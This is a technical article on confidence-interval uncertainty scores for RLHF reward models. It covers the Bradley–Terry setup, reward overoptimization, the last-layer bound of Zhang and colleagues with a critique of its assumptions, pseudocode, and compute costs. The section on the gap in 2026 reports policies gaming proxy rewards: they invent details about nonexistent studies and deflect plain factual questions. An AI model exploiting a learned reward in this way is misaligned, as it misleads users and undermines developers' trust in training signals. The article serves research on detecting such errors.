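# Confidence-interval uncertainty scores for reward models, and whether they flag errors in the learned reward

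## Learned rewards and the gap between estimated and true reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. Annotators then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any prompt and response a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher numbers. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step because a training run can need hundreds of thousands of grades.

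A learned reward is only an estimate of the true reward, and training can raise it while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Several groups have therefore tried to give each reward an uncertainty score that should be high where the estimate is unreliable. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) derives its score from the width of a confidence interval around the reward, using only quantities that the reward model already computes. Which errors such a score could detect depends on how they arise, and many arise from the training data and the loss.

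### From comparisons to a reward

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_c$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has an unobserved true reward $r^*$, and that the annotator picks $y_c$ with probability

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_c)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_c)} + e^{r^*(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\big),$$

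where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, a difference of 3 about 95 per cent.

Training searches for an estimated reward $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin, but adds roughly the size of the mistake when the model ranks it wrongly.

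The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with one layer added at the end. For each prompt and response the network computes a vector $e(x,y)$, the last-layer embedding, and the added layer, the reward head $\phi$, turns that vector into a number by a weighted sum:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \phi^\top e(x,y).$$

Training tunes both the embedding and the head, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding draws on the huge text corpora of pretraining and tends to generalize to new text, whereas the head's weights $\phi$ depend strictly on the preference data. They cite earlier experiments in which retraining only a network's last layer, on a smaller data set free of some spurious correlation, made the network much more robust to that correlation. If they are right, much of a reward's unreliability comes from $\phi$, and there are long-established statistical methods for expressing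 uncertainty about the weights of a linear model. The premise fails if the embedding has lost a distinction that matters, because no choice of weights can recover it.

### What comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses being compared, so adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every reward leaves it unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that two reward functions differing only by such an $f(x)$ give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy.

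The offset is therefore harmless in training, but it makes error harder to measure. A reward of 4 from one model and 1 from another may represent the same judgment, so the difference between them is meaningless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's responses had an average reward of zero, and scaled the reference rewards to unit variance. A single shift per model still leaves a separate offset for each prompt. These offsets cancel in comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and in changes to an average over a fixed set of prompts.

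An offset between groups of responses to the same prompt, however, is harmful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant $M$ to every reward in one group and subtracting it from every reward in the other leaves the loss unchanged for any $M$, because no recorded pair contains a response from each group. But a policy trained on the altered reward moves towards the favoured group. The paper concludes that Bradley–Terry training captures which response people prefer but never by how much. That seems too strong, because if annotators choose with the randomness the model assumes, the frequency of their choices determines the size of the reward difference. A 73 per cent majority, for example, means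 a difference of 1. The example is still valid, but the problem in it comes from the selection of pairs that annotators saw.

### Training the policy on an estimate

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model where training starts, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

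The *proxy reward* is the estimate $\hat r$ that training maximises. The *true reward* is the quality that developers want the proxy to measure. The *reward gap* for a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward, with both on the same scale, so a positive gap means the response is overrated. (The sign varies in the literature. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) subtract the proxy reward from the true reward in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.) *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

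The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the proxy reward into the true reward plus a gap $g$. The optimal policy for the proxy is then the optimal policy for the true reward with each probability multiplied by $e^{g/\beta}$ and rescaled. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response overrated by 1 gains a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, over one with an accurate score. Actual training stops well short of this optimum. The same paper found that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell far below the reward attainable for a given divergence. The factor therefore shows which responses training favours, but not how much more likely they become. Because training favours overrated responses, a reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons is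 a poor guide to its errors on the responses that training favours.

The gap between the proxy and the true reward becomes harmful when it is larger for the responses that training favours. If the gap is the same for every response, the proxy still ranks them all correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy need not cause any decline in true reward.

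### Measuring the gap with a gold model

Measuring the gap requires the true reward, but human labels are too expensive to collect throughout a training run. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was recorded as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then optimise against a proxy and score the result with the gold model at any point. The gold model is normally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to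 capture.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning by

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d),$$

and under best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, by $R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d)$ with its own constants. The constant $a$ governs the early gain and $c$ the rate at which it erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a/2c$ for best-of-$n$. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a proper test: the researchers chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller $c$. More comparisons helped as well, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly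 beat chance.

Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then still raises the true reward, by a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ of the proxy's rise. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues did not isolate this cause experimentally, but it is the main reason to hope that a measure of distance from the training data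 would rise as the true reward falls.

Because a gold model's labels are correct by definition, the experiment leaves out every case in which human labels fail to reflect what people want. The paper acknowledges this limitation and also warns that correlation between reward models might keep the synthetic results from carrying over to real settings.

### The gap in 2026

More recent work shows that the gap can grow without a collapse in true reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against proxy reward models built on the same base models. They used the average of two 8-billion-parameter gold models as the true reward, and measured all rewards in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores. By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.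 In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600, while gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across the main runs, gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), the gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties ten and fifty times as strong. This is thin evidence, but it agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty acts like early stopping, halting the policy somewhere along the curve without improving the curve itself. Some behaviour was also bad even though the gold reward stayed flat. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, policies trained against one proxy invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83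 to 95 per cent before training. Policies trained against another proxy began to deflect, and left 67 to 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered. An alarm triggered only by a fall in the true reward would have missed most of this behaviour.

Outright declines also still occur. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a language model to grade each response against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent.

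### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the width of an interval

A reward model can be uncertain because annotators disagree, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, or because it has limited data or knowledge, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 over two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. Ten thousand more votes would estimate that difference more precisely, but the annotators would still disagree. The uncertainty is epistemic when a response is in a style that the preference data never contained. Many different heads $\phi$ fit the data about equally well but give this response quite different rewards, and a few comparisons in that style would rule most of them out.

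A predicted probability of one half may mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has too little data to predict their preference, and the probability alone cannot distinguish the two. The fall in true reward probably comes from responses unlike the training data, so a useful warning has to track epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge, so the boundary of epistemic uncertainty is not perfectly sharp. For a reward model with a fixed embedding, we can reasonably treat it as uncertainty about $\phi$.

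A confidence interval expresses such uncertainty as a range. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, writes the bounds as $\hat r(x,y) \pm k\,u(x,y)$, where $u$ is an uncertainty estimate for each response and $k$ is a positive constant shared by all responses (written $\beta$ in the paper). The true reward should lie inside the interval with some stated probability. Multiplying $k$ by ten makes the intervals cover far more true rewards but doesn't change the order of responses from narrow to wide. Widths can therefore rank responses well even when the intervals are badly calibrated. The width also doesn't show the sign of an error, since an underrated response may have just as wide an interval as an overrated one.

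### Cost, and whether the width tracks the error

A warning score of this kind must add very little computation, and it must increase when the learned reward is wrong.

The best-known alternative, an ensemble, trains several reward models separately and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. All of them have to stay in memory while the policy trains. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and five take up 80, in addition to the policy and the copy of the starting model that the KL penalty requires. The same memory could hold one larger reward model, which would resist overoptimization better, according to the results of Gao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues avoid the extra models by summarising the embeddings of the preference data in one matrix, which is computed once. Scoring a new response then takes only a short calculation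 with that matrix and the response's embedding.

A confidence interval gives an upper bound on the distance between estimated and true reward. If its assumptions hold, a narrow interval rules out a large error, but a wide one doesn't imply a large error, because the estimate at its centre may still be accurate. If the assumptions fail, the error can be large even when the interval is narrow. A derivation therefore can't show whether wider intervals go with larger errors, which can only be tested by comparison with known true rewards.

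## Deriving a confidence interval from the reward model's last layer

Zhang and colleagues treat the embedding as fixed and bound the error in the reward head. Their Theorem 3.1 converts that bound into one on the error of any single reward. The algebra takes only a few lines, but the assumptions that connect it to a real reward model are much harder to defend. (The NeurIPS version of the paper is titled *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.)

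### From an error in the head to an error in the reward

Let $\hat\phi$ be the head that training produced and $\phi^*$ the head that would give the true reward. If the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, the error for one response is

$$r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top(\phi^* - \hat\phi).$$

The difference $\phi^* - \hat\phi$ is unknown, but the preference data limit its plausible size, more tightly in some directions than in others. Suppose the training embeddings vary a lot in their first coordinate and hardly at all in their second. A badly wrong first weight would mispredict many of the recorded choices, so training would have corrected it. The second weight could be badly wrong with little effect on the fit.

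The embedding matrix keeps track of this:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(e_{i,c}\,e_{i,c}^\top + e_{i,r}\,e_{i,r}^\top\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number, and $e_{i,c}$ and $e_{i,r}$ are the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response in the $i$-th of $N$ comparisons. $M$ defines a way of measuring the length of a vector $v$, namely $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$. Apart from the small $\lambda$ term, $\|v\|_M^2$ is the sum of $(e^\top v)^2$ over all training responses. In other words, it adds up the squared changes in the training rewards that would result from changing the head by $v$.

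The theorem needs a *confidence region* for the head, which is a statement that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\phi^* - \hat\phi\|_M \le b .$$

The heads that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\phi$, narrow in directions with a lot of data and long in directions with little. $b$ sets the ellipsoid's size, and a smaller $\delta$, meaning more confidence, requires a larger $b$.

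The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a limit for any response. Write the error as the inner product of $M^{-1/2}e$ and $M^{1/2}(\phi^*-\hat\phi)$. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

$$|e^\top(\phi^*-\hat\phi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}\;\cdot\;\|\phi^*-\hat\phi\|_M \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}.$$

The true reward will not be exactly linear in the embedding. Zhang and colleagues cover the part that no head can express with a constant, which gives the final bound:

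$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)} + \text{const}.$$

The confidence-interval score is the first term on the right. It equals the largest error that any head in the ellipsoid would produce for this response. The head that produces the largest error generally differs from one response to another.

### Directions with and without data

The matrix $M$ has perpendicular axes $v_1,\dots,v_d$ (its eigenvectors), each with a number $\lambda_j$ that measures how much training data lie along it. In these terms

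$$e^\top M^{-1}e = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(v_j^\top e)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The score is therefore the length of the embedding after dividing each coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. For example, in two dimensions with $\lambda_1 = 10{,}000$, $\lambda_2 = 4$, and $b=1$, an embedding of length 1 along the first axis has a score of 0.01. An embedding of the same length along the second axis has a score of 0.5, which is fifty times as large.

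If an embedding occurs $n$ times in the preference data, its score is at most $b/\sqrt n$. With $b=1$, for example, a response whose embedding occurs 100 times has a score of at most 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of data in units of the cloud's spread. Their version measures from the origin rather than from the cloud's centre, as is usual, so doubling an embedding doubles its score even if the training data covers its direction well. Because $M$ is a sum rather than an average, every interval shrinks as comparisons accumulate. $M$ contains no labels, so for a given embedding, the scores would be the same if the annotators had made the opposite choice every time.

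### The bandit algorithms behind the bound

Both the matrix and the square root come from research on contextual bandits, which are problems of repeated choice where only the chosen option yields feedback. For example, a news site that shows each visitor one article observes only whether the visitor clicked on that article. A common method describes each option by a feature vector $z$, estimates its payoff by a weighted sum, adds a bonus $\alpha\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ and chooses the option with the highest total. Here $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over past choices. The bonus makes the site try unfamiliar articles, and each trial adds to $V$, which reduces the bonus for similar articles.

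In a bandit, an overly wide interval does limited damage because it leads to trials that supply the missing data. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons gets no such correction, since the policy can produce thousands of responses in a poorly covered direction without adding any human labels there. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the interval pessimistically and optimise against low rewards within it.

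The confidence region comes from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which studies payoffs whose expected value is an increasing function of a weighted sum of features. This includes yes-or-no outcomes where the probability of a yes is the sigmoid of that sum. Comparisons fit this model if we use the difference between the two responses' features, $z_i = e(x^i,y_1^i)-e(x^i,y_2^i)$. Let the outcome be 1 if the annotator picks $y_1^i$ and 0 otherwise. Under Bradley–Terry, the outcome is 1 with probability $\sigma(z_i^\top\phi^*)$.

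Their argument starts from the condition that the best-fitting head satisfies, which in this notation implies

$$\sum_i \big[\sigma(z_i^\top\hat\phi)-\sigma(z_i^\top\phi^*)\big]z_i = \sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the random part of the annotator's choice. As $\hat\phi$ moves away from $\phi^*$, the left side grows at a rate of at least $\kappa V$, with $\kappa$ the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the relevant range. A head far from the truth would therefore require a large sum of noise:

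$$\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|_V \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i z_i\Big\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

The noise terms have mean zero and mostly cancel, so a concentration inequality limits the right side with probability $1-\delta$.

In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) extend the fixed-feature result to learned features. They train a neural network on past payoffs, use the output of its last hidden layer as the feature vector, and compute the bonus from that layer alone. The theorem for reward models combines this result with the fixed-feature one, but both require conditions that a reward model doesn't meet.

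### Carrying the head's bound over to comparisons

Li and colleagues build $V$ from the vectors that enter the fit. For comparisons those are differences between embeddings, so their argument gives a region in the norm of the difference matrix $H$. Zhang and colleagues cite the same argument for a region in the norm of $M$, but it doesn't give one. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records only the topic of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share its value, so its weight doesn't affect any predicted choice and could be anything. But if the coordinate is large throughout the data, a region in the norm of $M$ will still confine its weight to a narrow range. This gap in the proof is one reason to consider building the score from $H$. A bound from $H$ applies most naturally to the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, which is all that comparisons determine.

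Tuning the embedding on the labels used to fit the head causes a further problem. The noise cancels only if each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given the features $z_i$. Xu and colleagues meet this condition by computing each round's features with a network trained only on earlier rounds. A reward model's embedding and head both learn from the full set of comparisons, for up to three passes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the network has partly memorised the annotators' random choices, the features depend on the noise, and the interval is probably too narrow. Fitting the head on comparisons that weren't used to tune the network would remove this dependence.

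The work on last-layer retraining is the best available support for treating the embedding as fixed. In addition to the studies of spurious correlations, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels from a weaker model still classified well once its last layer was fitted to correct labels. So a noisy training signal doesn't necessarily ruin the embedding. These experiments support the view that much of the error is in the head, but because they used better labels to refit it, they don't show how large that error is when only the original labels are available.

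### How large b would have to be

Li and colleagues give a formula for $b$. With $n$ comparisons, a $d$-dimensional embedding and a noise parameter $s$, it is

$$b = \frac{s}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2n}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tune $b^2$ instead of evaluating such a formula. They choose among 1, 5, 10 and 15, so $b$ is never larger than 3.9.

It's instructive to put in numbers close to theirs. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has $d=4{,}096$, and their larger training set contained roughly 76,500 comparisons. For an outcome of 0 or 1 we can take $s=1/2$. The sigmoid's slope is never more than $1/4$, so $\kappa=1/4$ is the most favourable value possible. At 95 per cent confidence the formula then gives $b\approx173$, about 45 times the largest value they tried. (The bound on the noise in the appendix by Li and colleagues would double this figure.)

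Intervals of that size are too wide to be useful as intervals. For the two responses in a typical training pair, $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}=0.23$ if the comparisons cover all the dimensions. The difference between their rewards would then have a margin of error of ±40, when a difference of 3 already means that annotators agree 95 per cent of the time.

More realistic values of $\kappa$ make the margin wider. The sigmoid flattens as rewards move apart, and at a difference of 3 its slope is only 0.045, which makes $b$ more than five times as large. Li and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is strictly positive, but the proof for reward models includes only the condition $\kappa \geq 0$, and the bound is infinite when $\kappa = 0$.

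There is a much tighter result in the same paper. Li and colleagues note that Cauchy–Schwarz wastes a factor of about $\sqrt d$, because it allows the head's whole error to point in the worst direction for the response in question. Their Theorem 1 bounds the error in one given direction by

$$\frac{3s}{\kappa}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\;\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z},$$

with probability at least $1-3\delta$. With the same favourable values the multiplier is about 12. But the theorem requires data in every direction, and the requirement grows with $d^2$. For feature vectors of length at most 1, those values imply at least $2{,}048\,d^3$ comparisons, or more than 100 trillion for this embedding. The constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so the true requirement may be very much smaller. Still, no preference data set comes anywhere near the conditions under which the theorem would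 justify a $b$ of 12, let alone 3.9.

Bandit papers also commonly tune the multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as their precedent. Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for an $\alpha$ that includes the term $\sqrt\lambda\,B_\phi$, where $B_\phi$ is an upper bound on the length of the true head. In their experiments, they set $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.02$. Even with noiseless payoffs, that choice agrees with the theorem only if the true head has length at most 0.02.

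### The part of the reward that the head cannot express

The constant in the bound comes from Xu and colleagues, who write the true reward as

$$r^*(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top\phi^* + \phi_0^\top\,\nabla_w e(x,y;w_0)\,(w^*-w_0).$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights below the last layer, and the subscript 0 marks values before training. The second term is a remainder that describes, to a first approximation, how the output would change if the lower weights moved from $w_0$ to another setting $w^*$.

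The proof chooses $w^*$ so that the remainder equals whatever the first term leaves unexplained at a finite list of inputs. The equation would therefore hold for any $\phi^*$, including one that has nothing to do with human preferences, so it isn't a substantial claim about the true reward. Whether the true reward is nearly linear in the embedding depends only on the size of the remainder.

A suitable $w^*$ exists if the network is wide enough and its *neural tangent kernel* is positive definite. This kernel compares two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights. It is positive definite on a list of inputs if no input's gradient is a linear combination of the others. The list must include every input to which the result will apply, which in a bandit means all the options over the whole run. For a reward model, it must include every response the policy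 will ever produce. Many of these responses are near-copies of one another, which brings the kernel close to failing the condition.

Xu and colleagues limit the remainder at a single input by a constant times

$$d\,\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)\;(\mathbf r-\tilde{\mathbf r})^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf r-\tilde{\mathbf r})}\,,$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix, $\mathbf r$ lists the true rewards and $\tilde{\mathbf r}$ the network's outputs. Greater width doesn't reduce it, because the gradients grow with the square root of the width while the distance from $w_0$ to $w^*$ shrinks at the same rate. The expression also contains $\mathbf r-\tilde{\mathbf r}$, which is the reward gap. The "constant" is thus large when the reward model is badly wrong, and the theorem limits the gap by a quantity that grows with the gap.

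The bandit proof avoids this problem by comparing two options in the same round, so that only the difference between their remainders matters. Xu and colleagues get the same cancellation between two responses to one prompt by assuming that the gradient changes from one input to another at a rate limited by a fixed constant. But they also assume that the kernel is positive definite, which means the gradients at two different inputs differ by at least some multiple of the square root of the width. The supposed constant must then grow with the width, so the cancellation no longer follows.

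Annotators respond to the whole true reward, so fitting a head to their choices also pushes some of the remainder into the estimate $\hat\phi$. Xu and colleagues account for this by shifting the centre of their confidence region and keeping the shift as a separate term in the proof. Zhang and colleagues omit this term. Their first step treats the choices as if they came from $e^\top\phi^*$ alone, although in their second step the true reward also includes the remainder.

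The assumption of infinite width remains. Xu and colleagues recover the performance guarantee of a linear bandit when the width is at least the cube of the number of rounds and the error term under the square root stays bounded. Their experiments ran for 15,000 rounds, which would require a width of about 3.4 trillion, but their network had a width of 2,000. The theory also describes networks whose weights start random and barely change during training. The proof for reward models bounds the gradient by assuming Gaussian initial weights, but the actual reward model starts from a fine-tuned Llama.

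Zhang and colleagues answer that the kernel's convergence isn't limited to simple fully connected networks. They cite one paper that extends it to other architectures and another that analyses language model fine-tuning in terms of kernels. This addresses the objection that transformers fall outside the theory. The fine-tuning paper may also soften the objection about random weights, if a pretrained model's weights change so little during fine-tuning that a first-order approximation describes it well. Neither point gives the error at a given finite width, so the constant stays unknown.

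The method still worked when Xu and colleagues tested it on three classification data sets turned into bandit problems. Compared with always choosing the best option, it lost less payoff than a linear method, a method that measured uncertainty over all the network's weights, and another last-layer method. On one data set its runs took 783 seconds, against 19,028 for the method that used all the weights. So a last-layer width can be useful far outside the conditions of its theorem. In those experiments, though, the width was used only to guide exploration, and new feedback kept correcting its mistakes.

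### An ordering without coverage

The objections above do not affect one part of the theorem. Because the Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact, the score for a fixed embedding is the largest possible difference between the rewards that $\hat\phi$ and any other head in the ellipsoid give to a response. There is no support for the claim that the ellipsoid contains the true head with a stated probability when $b$ is 3.9 or less, or for the claim that the remainder is negligible. The theorem therefore gives no basis for a statement such as "the true reward lies in this interval with 95 per cent probability".

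The order of the scores doesn't depend on $b$, and there is a reasonable argument that it indicates which rewards have larger errors. Suppose the head's error is equally likely to point in any direction once the space is rescaled to make the ellipsoid a sphere. For an error on the ellipsoid's surface, the root-mean-square error in a response's reward is then its score divided by $\sqrt d$. Responses with higher scores therefore have larger errors on average, though with $d=4{,}096$ the root-mean-square error is 64 times smaller than the bound.

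This average is over many possible heads, but a trained reward model has only one, so a response can have a very wide interval and an accurate reward if its embedding happens to be perpendicular to that head's error $\phi^*-\hat\phi$. $M$ also weights every comparison equally, although some provide much more information about the head than others. In logistic regression, a pair whose rewards differ by 3 provides less than a fifth of the information of an evenly matched pair, so weighting pairs by their information could change how the score ranks responses. The remainder also varies between responses, even though it is called a constant. Where it is larger than the error in the head, the ranking by score may have little to do with the ranking by actual error.

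The derivation does not give a threshold for the score, so anyone using the score to trigger an alarm needs to set one using responses whose true reward is known.

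## Computing the score

Developers can add the confidence-interval score to a finished reward model without retraining. Nearly all the work comes before policy training starts. The most important choice is whether to build the matrix from single embeddings or from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair.

### The procedure

The version by Zhang and colleagues amounts to five steps:

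1. Run the finished reward model over the preference data and save the last-layer embedding of every chosen and every rejected response.
2. Add up the outer products $ee^\top$ of these embeddings.
3. Add the regulariser $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry, which gives the embedding matrix $M$.
4. Factorise $M$ once. The Cholesky factorisation finds a lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = M$.
5. For each new response, take the embedding from the forward pass that produces its reward, solve $Lu = e(x,y)$ for $u$, and multiply the length of $u$ by $b$.

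The last step gives the score because $e^\top M^{-1}e = e^\top(LL^\top)^{-1}e = \|L^{-1}e\|^2$. Zhang and colleagues precompute $M^{-1}$ and multiply by it, which gives the same score. Solving with $L$ takes half as many multiplications and loses less precision.

```
# once, after reward-model training
S = zeros(d, d)                                  # 64-bit
for x, y_c, y_r in preference_data:
    e_c, e_r = embed(x, y_c), embed(x, y_r)
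    S += outer(e_c, e_c) + outer(e_r, e_r)       # for M
    # S += outer(e_c - e_r, e_c - e_r)           # for H instead
L = cholesky(S + lam * identity(d))

# for every new response
def score(x, y, y_ref=None):
    z = embed(x, y)
    if y_ref is not None:
        z = z - embed(x, y_ref)
    return b * norm(solve_triangular(L, z))
```

The function `embed` must return the vector that enters the reward head, usually the one at the response's last token. If multiplying that vector by the head's weights doesn't reproduce the model's reward, the code is reading the wrong layer or position.

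Two more checks follow from the algebra. With $b=1$, no training response can score above 1 under $M$, since the sum includes its own outer product. The squared scores of all the training responses add up to $d-\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1})$, which is always less than the embedding's dimension $d$. For 76,500 comparisons and $d=4{,}096$, the root mean square of the scores is therefore at most 0.16. A value above either bound means there is a bug, such as using a matrix and embeddings from different checkpoints.

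Rounding can also make the factorisation inaccurate. If the 153,000 embeddings have length 10, the eigenvalues of the sum of their outer products total 15.3 million. Most of that total may lie along one axis, because embeddings often share a large average, and with $\lambda=0.01$ the largest eigenvalue could be a billion times the smallest. 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits, so it is safer to sum and factorise in 64-bit numbers and convert the result afterwards.

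The open-source Python package *RewardUQ* computes a close relative of this score. It includes a Bayesian linear head and returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. But it trains its own head on a frozen language model, so someone who wants to score an existing reward model still needs the few lines above.

### When to rebuild the matrix

The matrix is only valid for the network that produced its embeddings. If we train the reward model's lower layers further, or change the prompt template or the position where the code reads the embedding, $e(x,y)$ changes and we have to run a new forward pass on every response in the preference data. We also can't collect the embeddings during reward-model training, because the weights are still changing.

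Most other changes take less computation. If new comparisons arrive and the reward model stays the same, we add their outer products to the stored sum and factorise again. If we change $\lambda$, we only need to repeat the factorisation, provided we stored the sum without the regulariser. Changing $b$ multiplies every score by a constant. Updates to the policy don't affect the matrix, so we can use one factorisation for a whole training run.

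Adding comparisons to the matrix without refitting the head shrinks the intervals as if the head had been trained on the new data, even though its weights haven't changed. We should either refit the head when we add comparisons or leave the new ones out of the matrix.

### What it costs

The following figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume $d=4{,}096$, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, 76,500 comparisons and 500 tokens per response. They also count a forward pass as one multiplication per parameter per token, which slightly underestimates the true number.

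| Operation | How often | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass of the reward model | every response | 3.5 trillion |
| Embedding the preference data | once | 540,000 trillion |
| Summing outer products for $M$ | once | 2.6 trillion |
| Cholesky factorisation | once | 11 billion |
| Score from a precomputed inverse | every response | 17 million |

The matrix has $4{,}096^2$ entries, about 16.8 million, and takes up 67 MB in 32-bit numbers. Computing a score takes roughly 1/200,000 of the computation of the forward pass, which is already required. In their synthetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for 1,500 steps with 64 responses per batch, and scoring all 96,000 responses takes fewer multiplications than a single forward pass. Both the memory and the computation per score grow with the square of the embedding length $d$, so an embedding twice as long would need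 a 268 MB matrix.

Embedding the preference data is the only step that takes much compute. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so three epochs of reward-model training are equivalent to about nine forward passes over the data, and the score adds one more. Zhang and colleagues report about a day for reward modelling on eight A100 GPUs, which suggests the extra pass would take two or three hours. The saved embeddings take up 2.5 GB, and keeping them means that trying every choice discussed below takes little compute.

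### Which directions the comparisons inform

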